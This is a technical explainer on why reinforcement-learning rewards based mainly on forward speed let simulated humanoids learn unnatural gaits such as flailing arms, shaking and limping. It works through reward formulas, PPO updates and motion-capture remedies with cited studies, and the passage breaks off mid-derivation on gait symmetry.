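# Unnatural gaits from reward maximization, and the motion priors that correct them

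## How a simulated body learns to walk by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes to score higher next time. Researchers in machine learning, computer animation and robotics use this method to train simulated bodies to walk and run. The bodies learn to travel, often over difficult terrain, but many move in ways that no person or animal would.

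In a well-known case, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a humanoid to cross courses of hurdles, gaps and walls, with a reward that depended mainly on forward speed (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017, *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*). The humanoid got across. According to a short news item in Science Space Robots, *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk*, its legs moved in a familiar way, but it flailed its arms in the air or held them over its head. The reward has no term for arm position, and only a small torque penalty, summed over all the joints, applies to the arms. The humanoid therefore scores nearly the same with its arms overhead as with them at its sides, if it goes equally fast. In their account for the public, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) acknowledge that movements learned from scratch "often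 do not look human-like". Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018) lists the usual faults as jittering, asymmetric gaits and excessive movement of the limbs.

### The body and its motors

A simulated body consists of rigid pieces, called links, connected by joints. Its degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), a system that trains characters to imitate recorded motion, uses a humanoid of 13 links that is 1.62 metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms. Its knees and elbows are hinges with one angle each, and its other eight joints turn about three axes, which makes 28 joint angles. Six more numbers give the position and orientation of the pelvis, for a total of 34 degrees of freedom.

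No motor acts on those last six. A motor at the hip can swing the thigh relative to the pelvis, but the whole body moves forward only when something, normally a foot, pushes against the ground. The physics simulator computes that push. In MuJoCo, the simulator behind the 2017 humanoid, contacts can give slightly, and one solver handles both friction at the feet and joint limits. These calculations are approximate. Robohub warns that the simple bodies in most benchmarks match real dynamics only crudely, and that training can settle on movements that exploit a quirk of the simulator and would fail in the real world.

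The simplest kind of motor command is a torque, or turning force, for each joint. The humanoid in Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments, takes 17 torques at every time step, each between −0.4 and 0.4, and returns 348 numbers that describe the body's state. The 2017 DeepMind humanoid also used torque commands, with motors on 21 of its 28 degrees of freedom.

The alternative is a proportional-derivative controller, or PD controller. Here the learned program chooses a target angle for each joint, and a fixed formula turns the target into a torque:

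$$\tau = k_p(\hat{q} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

In this formula $\hat{q}$ is the target angle, $q$ the current angle and $\dot{q}$ the speed at which the joint is turning. The gain $k_p$ sets how hard the joint pulls toward its target, and $k_d$ sets how strongly it resists motion. Engineers usually pick both by hand. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this method to elastic strings pulling each joint toward its target, and cautions against assuming the joint will reach it. Most work on four-legged robots controls the joints this way, according to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024).

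Whether target angles work better than torques depends on the task. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) trained a two-dimensional biped, dog and raptor to imitate seven motions. Target angles gave the fastest learning on five of the seven, and direct torques ended among the poorest performers on all of them. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) studied bodies that learn to walk without an example to imitate. Target angles often sped up early training there, but the final score was sometimes lower than with torques. One constant set of target angles can hold a body upright, which earns some reward, so training can stop improving there. This is a local optimum, where small changes make the score worse although a much better behaviour exists further away.

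### Policy, reward and return

The learned program, called the policy, is a neural network that maps what the body senses to motor commands. The 2017 humanoid sensed its joint angles and speeds, the motion of its torso, contacts at its feet and legs, torques in its lower-limb joints, and the heights of the terrain ahead. DeepMimic's policy has two hidden layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, and issues commands 30 times a second. The simulator runs in much shorter time steps. In the PD experiments of Reda and colleagues, the physics ran at 1,200 steps a second, the PD controller recomputed its torques 300 times a second, and the policy set new targets 60 times a second, or once every 20 physics steps.

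After each decision the environment returns a reward, a single number for the whole body. The part that scores the goal is called the task reward. For walking, this is typically forward speed, with small deductions for effort and a constant bonus for every time step on which the body has not fallen. The size of that bonus strongly affects what the body learns. Reda and colleagues trained a two-dimensional walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then compared the results without counting the bonus in the score. A bonus of 1 did best by a clear margin. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward and rarely discovered a gait, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step.

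Training maximizes the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\theta$ is the weights of the policy network, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes, which vary. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At a common value of 0.99 and 60 decisions a second, a reward one second in the future counts for about 55% as much as an immediate one. The return depends only on these rewards, so a feature of the gait affects training only if it changes some $r_t$.

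An episode ends at a fall or at a time limit, commonly 1,000 steps. Heess and colleagues tried two definitions of a fall for their humanoid: the head coming within 0.9 metres of the feet, or within 1.1 metres of the ground. Ending the episode at a fall cuts off all later reward, so staying upright is valuable even when the reward has no term for it. It also keeps the training data from filling up with steps in which the body struggles on the floor. A walker that reaches the time limit, however, could have continued. Reda and colleagues found that learning improved significantly, especially for a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah", when the algorithm treated the time limit as an interruption and estimated the reward that would have followed.

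### How training changes the policy

A policy that always gave the same command in the same situation would never come across a better one. So during training, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each joint, and the program draws the command at random from that curve. This randomness is called exploration noise. A second network, the value function $V(s)$, estimates the return that usually follows from a state $s$. A command's advantage is how much better its outcome was than the value function predicted. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights to make commands with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*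 (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms in its class. PPO runs the current policy in several copies of the environment, estimates the advantages, and then makes several passes of updates over the same batch of data.

Reusing a batch saves simulation, but the estimates in it are trustworthy only for policies close to the one that collected it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the probability of a command under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximizes

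$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a good command has become 20% more likely than before, making it likelier still adds nothing to the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated control tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2 the average was 0.82. Without any limit it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, largely because of one task that went very badly. The 2017 humanoid used a variant of PPO that penalizes large changes to the policy instead of clipping them.

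### One time step

In an example with invented numbers, a humanoid under PD control is in mid-stride, with its right hip at 0.25 radians and turning at 0.5 radians a second. The policy receives these values along with the rest of the body's state.

The policy outputs 0.30 radians as the centre of the bell curve for the hip's target angle, which has a standard deviation of 0.10. The noise adds 0.10, so the target becomes 0.40. The hip is at 0.25 radians and moving at 0.5 radians per second, so with $k_p = 200$ and $k_d = 10$, the PD formula gives a torque of 200 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.5 = 25 newton-metres. The simulator holds this torque constant for simplicity and advances the body by a sixtieth of a second. The foot pushes a little harder than usual, and the reward is 1.5.

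Until now the body has averaged a reward of 1 per step. At a discount of 0.99, a steady reward of 1 adds up to 100, and the value function assigns 100 to the states before and after the step. Peng and van de Panne give the simplest form of the advantage as the reward, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. For this step, which earned a reward of 1.5, the advantage is 1.5 + 99 − 100 = 0.5, so the step went better than expected.

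For a bell-curve policy, the gradient for the centre is the command's deviation from the centre, divided by the variance and multiplied by the advantage. For the hip this is (0.10 / 0.01) × 0.5 = 5. A step size of 0.001 then moves the centre from 0.30 to 0.305 radians, which makes the command that worked about 5% more likely. If only this joint changed, PPO's 20% limit would take effect when the centre reached about 0.32. In a real run, the update averages over thousands of timesteps and changes the network's weights, which also shifts the output in similar states.

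Suppose that on the same step the noise also raised the left shoulder's target by 0.15 radians. The reward is one number for the whole body, so the shoulder gets the same advantage of 0.5 and its centre moves up by 0.0075 radians, even if the arm had nothing to do with the extra speed. Over a large batch these accidental shifts mostly cancel, because an irrelevant arm movement comes before good results about as often as before poor ones. This leaves the shoulder roughly where it was but does not bring the arm down to the side.

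### Seeds

A random number generator produces the noise and the networks' starting weights, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a training system built on the Gazebo robot simulator, tests the seed's effect on a hovering task. The learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs that differed only in seed spread widely.

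That spread can make runs of the same algorithm look as if they came from different ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran a predecessor of PPO ten times on the half-cheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant margin.

For a humanoid, the random seed changes the gait as well as the score. Heess and colleagues found much more diverse results for the humanoid than for their simpler bodies, using the same settings. Some differences in behaviour came with differences in learning speed or final score, which suggested to them that the weaker runs were stuck in a local optimum. Other differences did not, which suggested that the task had alternative solutions. A video of one odd gait therefore shows only one of several outcomes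 that the same reward could have produced.

### What motion capture records

The main remedy for unnatural gaits uses recordings of natural ones. Motion capture records a moving person or animal, typically with cameras and markers on the body, and software converts the recording into a sequence of poses. Each pose gives the angle of every joint and the position of the pelvis at one instant, and the differences between successive poses give the speeds. The walking clip in DeepMimic lasts 1.26 seconds, or about 38 poses at the policy's rate of 30 steps a second.

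The recording does not include the torques that the muscles produced, or the commands that would produce the same motion in a simulated body. Those commands depend on the body. The simulated Atlas robot in DeepMimic weighs 169.8 kilograms, almost four times as much as the humanoid, so the same recorded walk requires very different torques in the two. Peng and van de Panne point out that a reference motion an animator made by hand may break the laws of physics, in which case the simulated body can only come close to it.

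Feeding the recorded angles to the PD controllers as targets does not solve the problem. A PD controller produces no torque when its joint is still and at its target, so a bent knee that carries the body's weight must rest some way off its target. The recording therefore does not contain the right target. The pelvis also has no motor acting on it directly, so no target controls its tilt, and a small error in balance can grow into a fall.

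The recording contains a person's poses but not the commands that produced them, so a network cannot simply learn to copy the commands. DeepMimic instead rewards the policy according to how closely the simulated body matches the poses, and the policy has to find the commands by trial and error. Peng and colleagues needed 61 million time steps to train the walk, or more than three weeks of simulated time.

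## Why a reward for forward progress leaves the gait open

Recorded motion supplies something that the reward leaves out, and the reward for the 2017 DeepMind humanoid shows how much that is. Heess and colleagues give it in an appendix:

$$r = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2 + 0.02$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed and $v_y$ is sideways speed, both in metres per second, and $y$ is the distance in metres from the centre line of the track. The vector $u$ lists the 21 motor commands, and $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. The cap $v_{\max}$ is usually 4 metres per second, the pace of a steady run.

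Each metre per second of forward speed earns one point per step, up to the cap. The next term subtracts a small amount that grows with the body's speed in any direction. Above the cap, only this deduction still changes with speed, so running at 5 metres per second scores slightly less than running at 4. The $y$ term penalizes distance from the middle of the track, and the $u$ term penalizes effort.

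The last 0.02 is a bonus for every step without a fall. It is the same in every posture, so it can raise the value of staying up but cannot directly favour one way of moving. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) make this point in *PhySA* about a more elaborate bonus of their own. Every 200,000 steps, an AI model that judges images rated clips of their humanoid, and training added that rating to the reward at every step until the next rating. Removing this bonus from their full system, or changing its weight fourfold, had no measurable effect. Used without the rest of the system, however, the bonus more than doubled the humanoid's joint acceleration. A constant bonus can therefore still change the gait, presumably because it makes survival more valuable.

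The table works through one step for a humanoid that runs at 4 metres a second, half a metre off centre, with every motor at half strength. It assumes that full strength is a command of 1 or −1 and that six of the 21 motors are in the arms.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | +4.000 |
| Deduction for overall speed | −0.080 |
| Distance from the centre line | −0.013 |
| Effort, 15 motors in the legs and trunk | −0.075 |
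| Effort, six motors in the arms | −0.030 |
| Bonus for not falling | +0.020 |
| Total | 3.822 |

None of these numbers depends on where the arms are, whether the left leg moves like the right, or how abruptly the commands change from one step to the next.

### What moving the arms costs

Running six motors at half strength adds a penalty of 0.02 × 6 × 0.5² = 0.03, which is 0.8% of the total. Below the cap, about 0.03 metres a second of extra speed makes up for it. If waving the arms raises the humanoid's speed from 3.00 to 3.04 metres a second, waving scores higher than holding them still.

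At the cap, extra speed adds no reward, so arm movement has to offset its penalty of 0.03 per step some other way, such as by preventing falls. If the discount factor is 0.99, the rest of a long run at 3.82 points a step is worth about 380 points, and a fall loses all of them. Arm movement therefore breaks even if it prevents one fall in about 12,600 steps, or about a dozen episodes of 1,000 steps.

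These sums rest on the two assumptions in the table because Heess and colleagues give the number of motors, but not their places on the body or the range of the commands. DeepMind's *humanoid.xml* (2021), a model file included with the MuJoCo simulator, has 21 motors, with two at each shoulder and one at each elbow, and limits every command to between −1 and 1. The humanoid in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of test environments, also has 21 joints and the same command range. Both models may differ from the 2017 body. The 2021 file lists 27 degrees of freedom and the 2017 paper lists 28, although the extra one may come only from storing the body's orientation as four numbers instead of three.

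The reward would also be unworkable if $u$ were in newton-metres. In the 2021 file, a full command produces 20 newton-metres at each shoulder motor and 40 at the elbow. Using the arms at half strength would then incur a penalty of 24 points a step, six times the maximum reward for speed, and no humanoid would learn to run with its arms in motion. The actual penalty depends only on the command and ignores the motor's strength. A full command to the strongest hip motor produces 120 newton-metres and incurs the same 0.02 penalty as a full command to a shoulder motor.

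The humanoid in Gymnasium has much the same imbalance. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, its reward at each step is 1.25 points per metre a second of forward speed, with no cap, plus 5 points for not falling, minus 0.1 times the sum of squared motor commands. Six of its 17 motors are in the arms. Running those six at half strength, a command of 0.2, subtracts 0.024 points, which 0.02 metres a second of extra speed offsets. Even at full strength they subtract 0.096 points, while a humanoid moving at 4 metres a second receives about 10 points a step.

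### Three causes of an odd gait

A humanoid might learn to run with its arms overhead for three reasons. Several gaits, natural and odd, may earn about the same return. The odd gait may earn more than any natural one. Or training may have missed a gait that earns more. This report uses "reward hacking" only for the second case, though people often apply the term to all three.

To define them exactly, let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the network can represent, $J(\pi)$ the average return of policy $\pi$, and $J^*$ the highest return that any policy in $\Pi$ can reach. The set of near-optimal policies is

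$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi \in \Pi : J(\pi) \ge J^* - \varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a shortfall small enough to ignore. A reasonable minimum for $\varepsilon$ is the typical difference in score between repeated runs, because training cannot reliably separate policies that differ by less. Let $N$ be the set of policies whose gait a viewer would accept as natural.

The objective is underdetermined when $\Pi_\varepsilon$ contains policies both inside and outside $N$. The seed, the algorithm and the starting weights then determine which one training reaches. Exact ties are rare, because the effort penalty gives idle arms 0.03 more points a step than arms that run at half strength for no benefit. But if $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the return in the table, or 0.038 points a step, $\Pi_\varepsilon$ includes policies whose arms run at 56% strength for no benefit. The same allowance would cover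 a humanoid that runs 0.04 metres a second slower, or nearly 0.9 metres off centre.

When $\Pi_\varepsilon$ contains nothing from $N$, even the best natural gait falls short of the optimal return by more than $\varepsilon$, and the odd gait earns more reward. More training would not help here, because a better optimizer would find the odd gait more reliably.

Training is stuck in a local optimum when the policy it produces lies outside $\Pi_\varepsilon$. This is a failure of the search and can occur under any reward. It can also occur alongside either of the other two problems, since a policy that escapes the local optimum may improve into a different odd gait.

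The remedy depends on why the odd gait appears. If the natural and odd gaits score equally, a small extra reward for natural movement can make the natural one score higher with almost no loss of speed. If the odd gait scores higher, the extra reward must outweigh the difference, and the humanoid will run a little slower or fall a little more. If training is stuck in a local optimum, changing how it explores or which states episodes start in may help more than adding another term to the reward.

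### Telling the causes apart

A local optimum is the easiest to confirm. If another run with the same settings scores clearly higher, the first run was stuck. Similar scores across runs don't rule out a local optimum, because nobody knows $J^*$ for a humanoid and the best score so far is only a lower bound on it.

Finding out whether an odd gait earns more reward than a natural one, or the same amount, requires an estimate of how well a natural gait can score. One way to get this is to train a policy to imitate recorded running and then continue training with the task reward alone. If the gait stays natural and its return matches that of the odd policies, the two gaits earn the same reward. If the return rises as the arms start to wave, waving earns more. Holding a trained runner's arms at its sides is a worse test, because the runner learned to balance with its arms moving and may fall when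 they are held still. Even the better test can mislead, since the natural gait may score low only because its training went badly.

Heess and colleagues did not run such a test. They blamed the humanoid's "visually unsatisfactory gaits" on redundancies in the task, local optima, or both, and thought the problem came largely from the body's many degrees of freedom. That account fits the differences between seeds, only some of which affected the score. On every kind of terrain, they also obtained several humanoids that scored well and moved in a pleasing way. If those scores were near the best, odd gaits did not earn much more reward than pleasing ones, though the researchers themselves judged which gaits were pleasing.

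Of their simpler bodies, the planar walker has two legs and six motors and cannot move sideways. It learned to jump hurdles and gaps and to crouch under platforms, and did so reliably across seeds. The quadruped, with eight motors, showed only small variations. The walker's reward is

$$r = 10\,v_x + 0.5\,n_z - |\Delta_h - 1.2| - 10\,I[\Delta_h < 0.3] - 0.1\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

where $n_z$ is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down, $\Delta_h$ is the height of the torso above the feet in metres, and $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Relative to speed, effort is half as expensive here as for the humanoid. Cheap effort alone therefore does not produce a wide spread of gaits. The walker has no arms, few spare joints and a reward for posture, and the experiments do not show which of these matters most. Reliable skills also do not have to look natural.

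*TD-GRPC* (2025) compared three algorithms for training the H1-2 humanoid robot on the same tasks with the same reward. The robot walked and ran backwards when trained with TD-MPC2 or TD-M(PC)², and went forwards with TD-GRPC. Yet TD-GRPC and TD-M(PC)² both scored above 800 on one task and above 750 on another. This is good evidence that the reward depended little on which way the robot faced, although the two algorithms' scores may still have differed above those thresholds.

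*FastTD3* (2025) trained the Unitree G1, another humanoid robot, with PPO and a newer algorithm, also called FastTD3, using the same reward. PPO produced a natural walk, while FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made its gait unsuitable for the real robot. Stronger penalties smoothed FastTD3's gait, but with them PPO trained slowly and the robot walked too slowly. The paper's proposed explanation is that engineers usually adjust rewards until PPO's results look right. If so, a natural gait from PPO is weak evidence that the reward singles out natural gaits. Without both algorithms' returns under the shared reward, it is unclear whether the two gaits scored equally or PPO failed to find a higher-scoring gait with abrupt arm movements.

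*DeepMind Control Suite* by design lets different movement styles earn the same reward, and notes that for its humanoid "many movement styles are possible solutions". *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, across its tasks, policies with good scores differ in how human they look, and that in some tasks the more human-like policy scores below the best.

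### Varied terrain

Heess and colleagues proposed to narrow the set of near-optimal policies without changing the reward. They suggested that odd gaits come partly from overfitting, in which training finds a peculiar solution that works only in one setting. A humanoid that trains on many kinds of ground maximizes the average

$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\left[J_e(\pi)\right]$$

where $D$ is the range of courses and $J_e$ is the return on course $e$. To take an invented example, a body that barely lifts its feet and one that steps high might each earn 3.8 points a step on flat ground. If half of the courses have hurdles and the shuffling body falls at the first one, it loses nearly half its average return and drops out of $\Pi_\varepsilon$.

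Heess and colleagues tested part of this idea by training planar walkers and quadrupeds on flat ground or on hurdles, then changing the friction, slope, motor strength and surface roughness. The bodies trained on hurdles did notably better in some of these tests. In a separate test, a planar walker improved faster when the hurdles grew taller along the course than when tall and short ones came in random order. That result is relevant to local optima because a walker has to clear a hurdle by chance before it can learn to do so, and this almost never happens when the hurdles are tall.

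Neither test measures how many different gaits remain. Heess and colleagues did not compare the spread of humanoid gaits on flat ground with that on varied ground, and the humanoids they trained on hurdles, gaps and walls still differed widely between seeds. Terrain also does little to constrain the arms. A hurdle trips a runner that drags a foot, but not one that holds its arms overhead. Heess and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim that environmental variations will be sufficient".

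### Speed rewards in 2025 and 2026

Simulators and algorithms have improved since 2017, but rewards based mainly on speed still often produce odd gaits. In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) trained a simulated humanoid with 21 motors on a forward-speed reward alone, at target speeds of 1 and 4 metres a second. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses past experience, and prevented the body from moving sideways or turning. At both speeds, the humanoid's strides were asymmetric, and it lifted its feet less than the humanoid trained with their own method. Confining a body to a plane, as was also done with the 2017 walker, therefore does not guarantee a symmetric gait. Liu and Lau measured both humanoids by their distance from a simplified walking model, but only their own method had used that model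 in training. They did not report how the two humanoids' speed rewards compared, and their result does not identify the cause of the odd gait.

Fu and colleagues measured joint acceleration, which is high when movement is jerky, on the Gymnasium humanoid. After 2.6 million steps and over three seeds, their added penalties lowered it by 26 to 32% compared with plain PPO and two other methods. Their humanoid also had shorter episodes, so jerky movement may have helped the others stay up and earn more reward. But the evidence is thin. Even in a longer run of their method, episodes lasted only about 1.9 seconds, and 2.6 million steps is a small fraction of the 61 million that DeepMimic needed for its walk, so plain PPO may not have finished learning.

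Engineers working on real robots describe the same problem, though without testing it. In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) at the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics warn that policies without careful reward shaping can exploit the reward and move unnaturally or too aggressively. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) says that a full-sized humanoid has "many asymmetric or unstable gait solutions" because of its high dimensionality.

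In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, however, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) produced humanlike sprinting in simulation with a reward about as simple as the 2017 one. The reward combines speed along the track, a fixed bonus for not falling or breaking the rules of the event, and a penalty for pushing joints past their limits. It has no term for energy or symmetry, and training used no recorded motion. The simulated sprinter lands on its toes, lifts its thighs high and straightens the leading leg before contact, as human sprinters do. Wang and colleagues call the motion "near visually realistic" and report strong agreement with measurements of real sprinters.

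The body Wang and colleagues used differs greatly from DeepMind's. It has 136 muscles with elastic tendons, and its strength and proportions match those of an international-level sprinter. Its muscles respond to commands with a delay, with time constants of about 10 milliseconds to build up force and 40 to release it, so a command cannot move a joint instantly. The task is also more demanding because speed has no cap, and probably few gaits come close to a sprinter's top speed, whereas many can reach 4 metres a second. Wang and colleagues left out energy costs because they studied only maximum effort, and they note that researchers typically include such costs for walking and slow jogging. Because the body, the task and the algorithm all differ from the 2017 experiment, we can't tell from the comparison which of them made the gait natural.

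With the simple reward, Wang and colleagues still had to make adjustments by hand, but to the body model instead of the reward. In the sprinter's original model, one of the spheres that represent contact under the heel gave unrealistic leverage and grip, and policies landed on their heels to use it. Wang and colleagues raised the sphere and reduced its friction, which discouraged heel-striking. One hip muscle also produced implausibly large forces when the hip rotated far, which made the swinging leg turn too much, so they adjusted the model to correct such forces.

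## How flailing arms, shaking and limping arise, and how they are measured

Flailing arms, shaking joints and limps often occur together in the same body but have separate causes. This section starts with the arms because biomechanics researchers have measured what arm movement does for people, and the same physics applies to a simulated humanoid.

### Flailing arms

When a leg swings forward, it carries angular momentum (the rotational counterpart of momentum) around the body's vertical axis, and the trunk tends to twist the other way. A walker can cancel the twist by swinging the arms opposite to the legs. Otherwise, friction between the standing foot and the ground has to resist it.

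*Dynamic arm swinging in human walking* (Collins, Adamczyk and Kuo, 2009) studied arm swing with a simple model and with people. The model's arms swung freely, and no torques drove its arms or legs. The people walked normally, with their arms held still, with their arms strapped down, and with each arm swinging in step with the leg on the same side. Holding the arms still took 12% more energy than normal walking, strapping them down 7% more, and swinging them in step with the same-side leg 26% more, according to Indiana Public Media's summary for the public, *Have you ever wondered why we swing our arms while walking?* Medical Xpress (2009) adds that this last pattern reduced the energy used by the shoulder muscles, even though the whole body used more.

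Runners also use more energy when they don't swing their arms. In *The metabolic cost of human running is swinging*, the increase was 3% with the hands behind the back, 9% with the arms across the chest and 13% with the hands on top of the head. The last pose resembles that of the 2017 DeepMind humanoid. Without arm swing, the runners rotated their shoulders and pelvis more, probably to offset the swing of their legs.

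Part of the benefit is balance. *The effects of arm swing amplitude and lower-limb asymmetry on gait stability* describes an experiment in which walking without arm swing took extra energy, but less so when an outside support steadied the walkers sideways. A quick arm movement can also stop a fall. If the body tips forward and the arms whirl forward too, the rest of the body turns back. Ignoring the push from the ground, the two rotations balance:

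$$I_{\text{arms}}\,\omega_{\text{arms}} = I_{\text{rest}}\,\omega_{\text{rest}}$$

where $I$ is the moment of inertia, or resistance to turning, and $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. If the arms have a tenth of the moment of inertia of the rest of the body, whirling them at 10 radians a second turns the rest back at 1 radian a second.

Moving its arms can therefore help a simulated humanoid, but it has little incentive to swing them as people do. The human pattern saves metabolic energy, but the 2017 reward has no term for metabolic energy or for trunk twisting, and a simulated foot can resist the twist without tiring. *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a real walker would be less likely to flail its arms because flailing would waste energy.

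*Human-like arm swing strategies in ES–SAC humanoid gait* (Ayyıldız and Polat, 2026) compares three arm patterns on a simulated humanoid with eight motors, three in each leg and one at each shoulder. The arms were locked, swung in phase with the leg on the same side, or swung in counter-phase to it, as people's arms do. Ayyıldız and Polat trained five policies for each pattern on flat ground and tested them on flat and rough ground.

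| | Locked | In phase | Counter-phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, flat (m/s) | 1.01 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| Torque per unit of speed, flat (N·m·s/m) | 196 | 190 | 210 |
| Energy per metre, flat (J) | 534 | 557 | 546 |
| Speed, rough (m/s) | 1.06 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| Energy per metre, rough (J) | 491 | 554 | 482 |
| Sideways drift, rough (m) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Both arm swings were more than 50% faster than locked arms, but differed little from each other. The in-phase swing was 5% faster on flat ground than the human, counter-phase swing and used 5% less total torque, so a reward for speed with a penalty on torque would score it higher. It used 7% more power, but the speed and power terms in Ayyıldız and Polat's own reward (2 points per metre per second and −0.0005 points per watt) still give it about 2.79 points a step, compared with 2.66 for the counter-phase swing.

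The counter-phase swing did not emerge by itself, because Ayyıldız and Polat gave each swinging condition a reward for its own arm pattern. Their study therefore compares the effects of the patterns but does not show which one training would produce without those rewards. The rough-ground results also varied widely. In their abstract, they credit the counter-phase swing with better sideways tracking on rough ground, but it had the larger drift in their measurements.

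Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, trained a humanoid with a heavier effort penalty than usual and a rule that encouraged symmetry, but no reward for arm swing. It mostly relaxed its arms when walking and swung them opposite to its legs when running. This suggests that training can produce the human pattern if wasted effort is penalized heavily enough.

### Shaking

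Shaking begins with full-strength commands. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses results from control theory to explain why trained policies so often produce them. Bang-bang control means switching between full-strength commands in opposite directions.

Over a short time step, the effect of a motor command on the body is nearly proportional to the command. If a command of 1 to one motor raises the future return by $b$, then a command $a$ between −1 and 1 raises it by about $ba$. When the reward doesn't penalize effort, the best command is therefore 1 if $b$ is positive and −1 if $b$ is negative, however small $b$ is.

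A cost proportional to the size of the command, $c|a|$, makes it best to do nothing when $b$ lies between $-c$ and $c$, and to use full strength otherwise. With a squared cost, $ca^2$, the best command is

$$a^* = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{b}{2c},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

This gives a graded command only while $b$ is between $-2c$ and $2c$. In the 2017 humanoid's reward $c$ is 0.02, so full strength is best whenever it would raise the return by at least 0.04 points. That is about 1% of the humanoid's reward for a single step at 4 metres a second, so the squared penalty hardly restrains the motors.

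Seyde and colleagues tested how much policies need motor commands between the two extremes. They replaced the usual bell curve over commands with a choice between the extremes for each motor, and trained with four algorithms on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The restricted policies generally scored as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary policies also moved toward the extremes on their own, especially on the planar walker and the quadruped. The evidence is weaker for the humanoid, because a restricted network that learned to copy a trained policy's commands did well on every task except the humanoid's.

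Yu and colleagues trained a biped with no upper body to walk at 1 metre a second, using different penalties on effort. With the full penalty, plain PPO learned to stand still or fall slowly. With a quarter of the penalty, it walked without falling, but jerkily, and its average torque score was 5.96. Their own method, which kept the full penalty and supported the body with outside forces early in training, scored 2.01. They say that designers usually keep the effort penalty low for fear of harming the main task.

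Full-strength commands cause shaking when $b$ keeps changing sign. A joint near its best position gets a full push, overshoots, and gets a full push back. In theory the best command may have to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which control theorists call chattering. In a simulation the control rate limits how often the command can reverse, because it can do so only once per decision.

At a higher control rate, the reversals interfere less with the task. If a motor accelerates a joint at 100 radians per second squared, reversing direction at every decision, the joint moves back and forth by 1.6 degrees at 30 decisions a second, 0.4 degrees at 60 and 0.1 degrees at 120. Seyde and colleagues make the same point more generally, explaining that the body's inertia smooths out the jumps in the command. The motors work as hard as before, but the feet land in nearly the same places and the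 reward for speed barely changes.

Exploration noise adds to the shaking because training draws new noise at every decision. At the hip in the earlier worked example, the noise alone causes jolts of about 20 newton-metres, so the policy learns on a body that is already shaking. Jitter in the policy's own output resembles this noise and has little effect on the outcome, so the advantage estimates provide little signal for removing it. Switching off the noise after training does not remove any jitter the network has learned.

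Errors in simulated contact can reward shaking. Mishra and colleagues list perfect floors and instant, noise-free motors among the differences between simulators and the real world. A foot that taps the ground many times a second can get a small push each time, and if the simulator makes each push slightly too large or directs it too far forward, the error adds up. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) attribute a quadruped's movement by vibrating its legs to inaccurate simulator dynamics.

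### Limping

A body with identical left and right sides may still learn to limp, because every policy has a mirror image that scores exactly the same. For any state $s$, let $M(s)$ be the mirrored state, with the left and right joints swapped and sideways positions and speeds reversed. Let $M$ do the same to commands. The mirror image of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\pi'(s) = M(\pi(M(s)))$$

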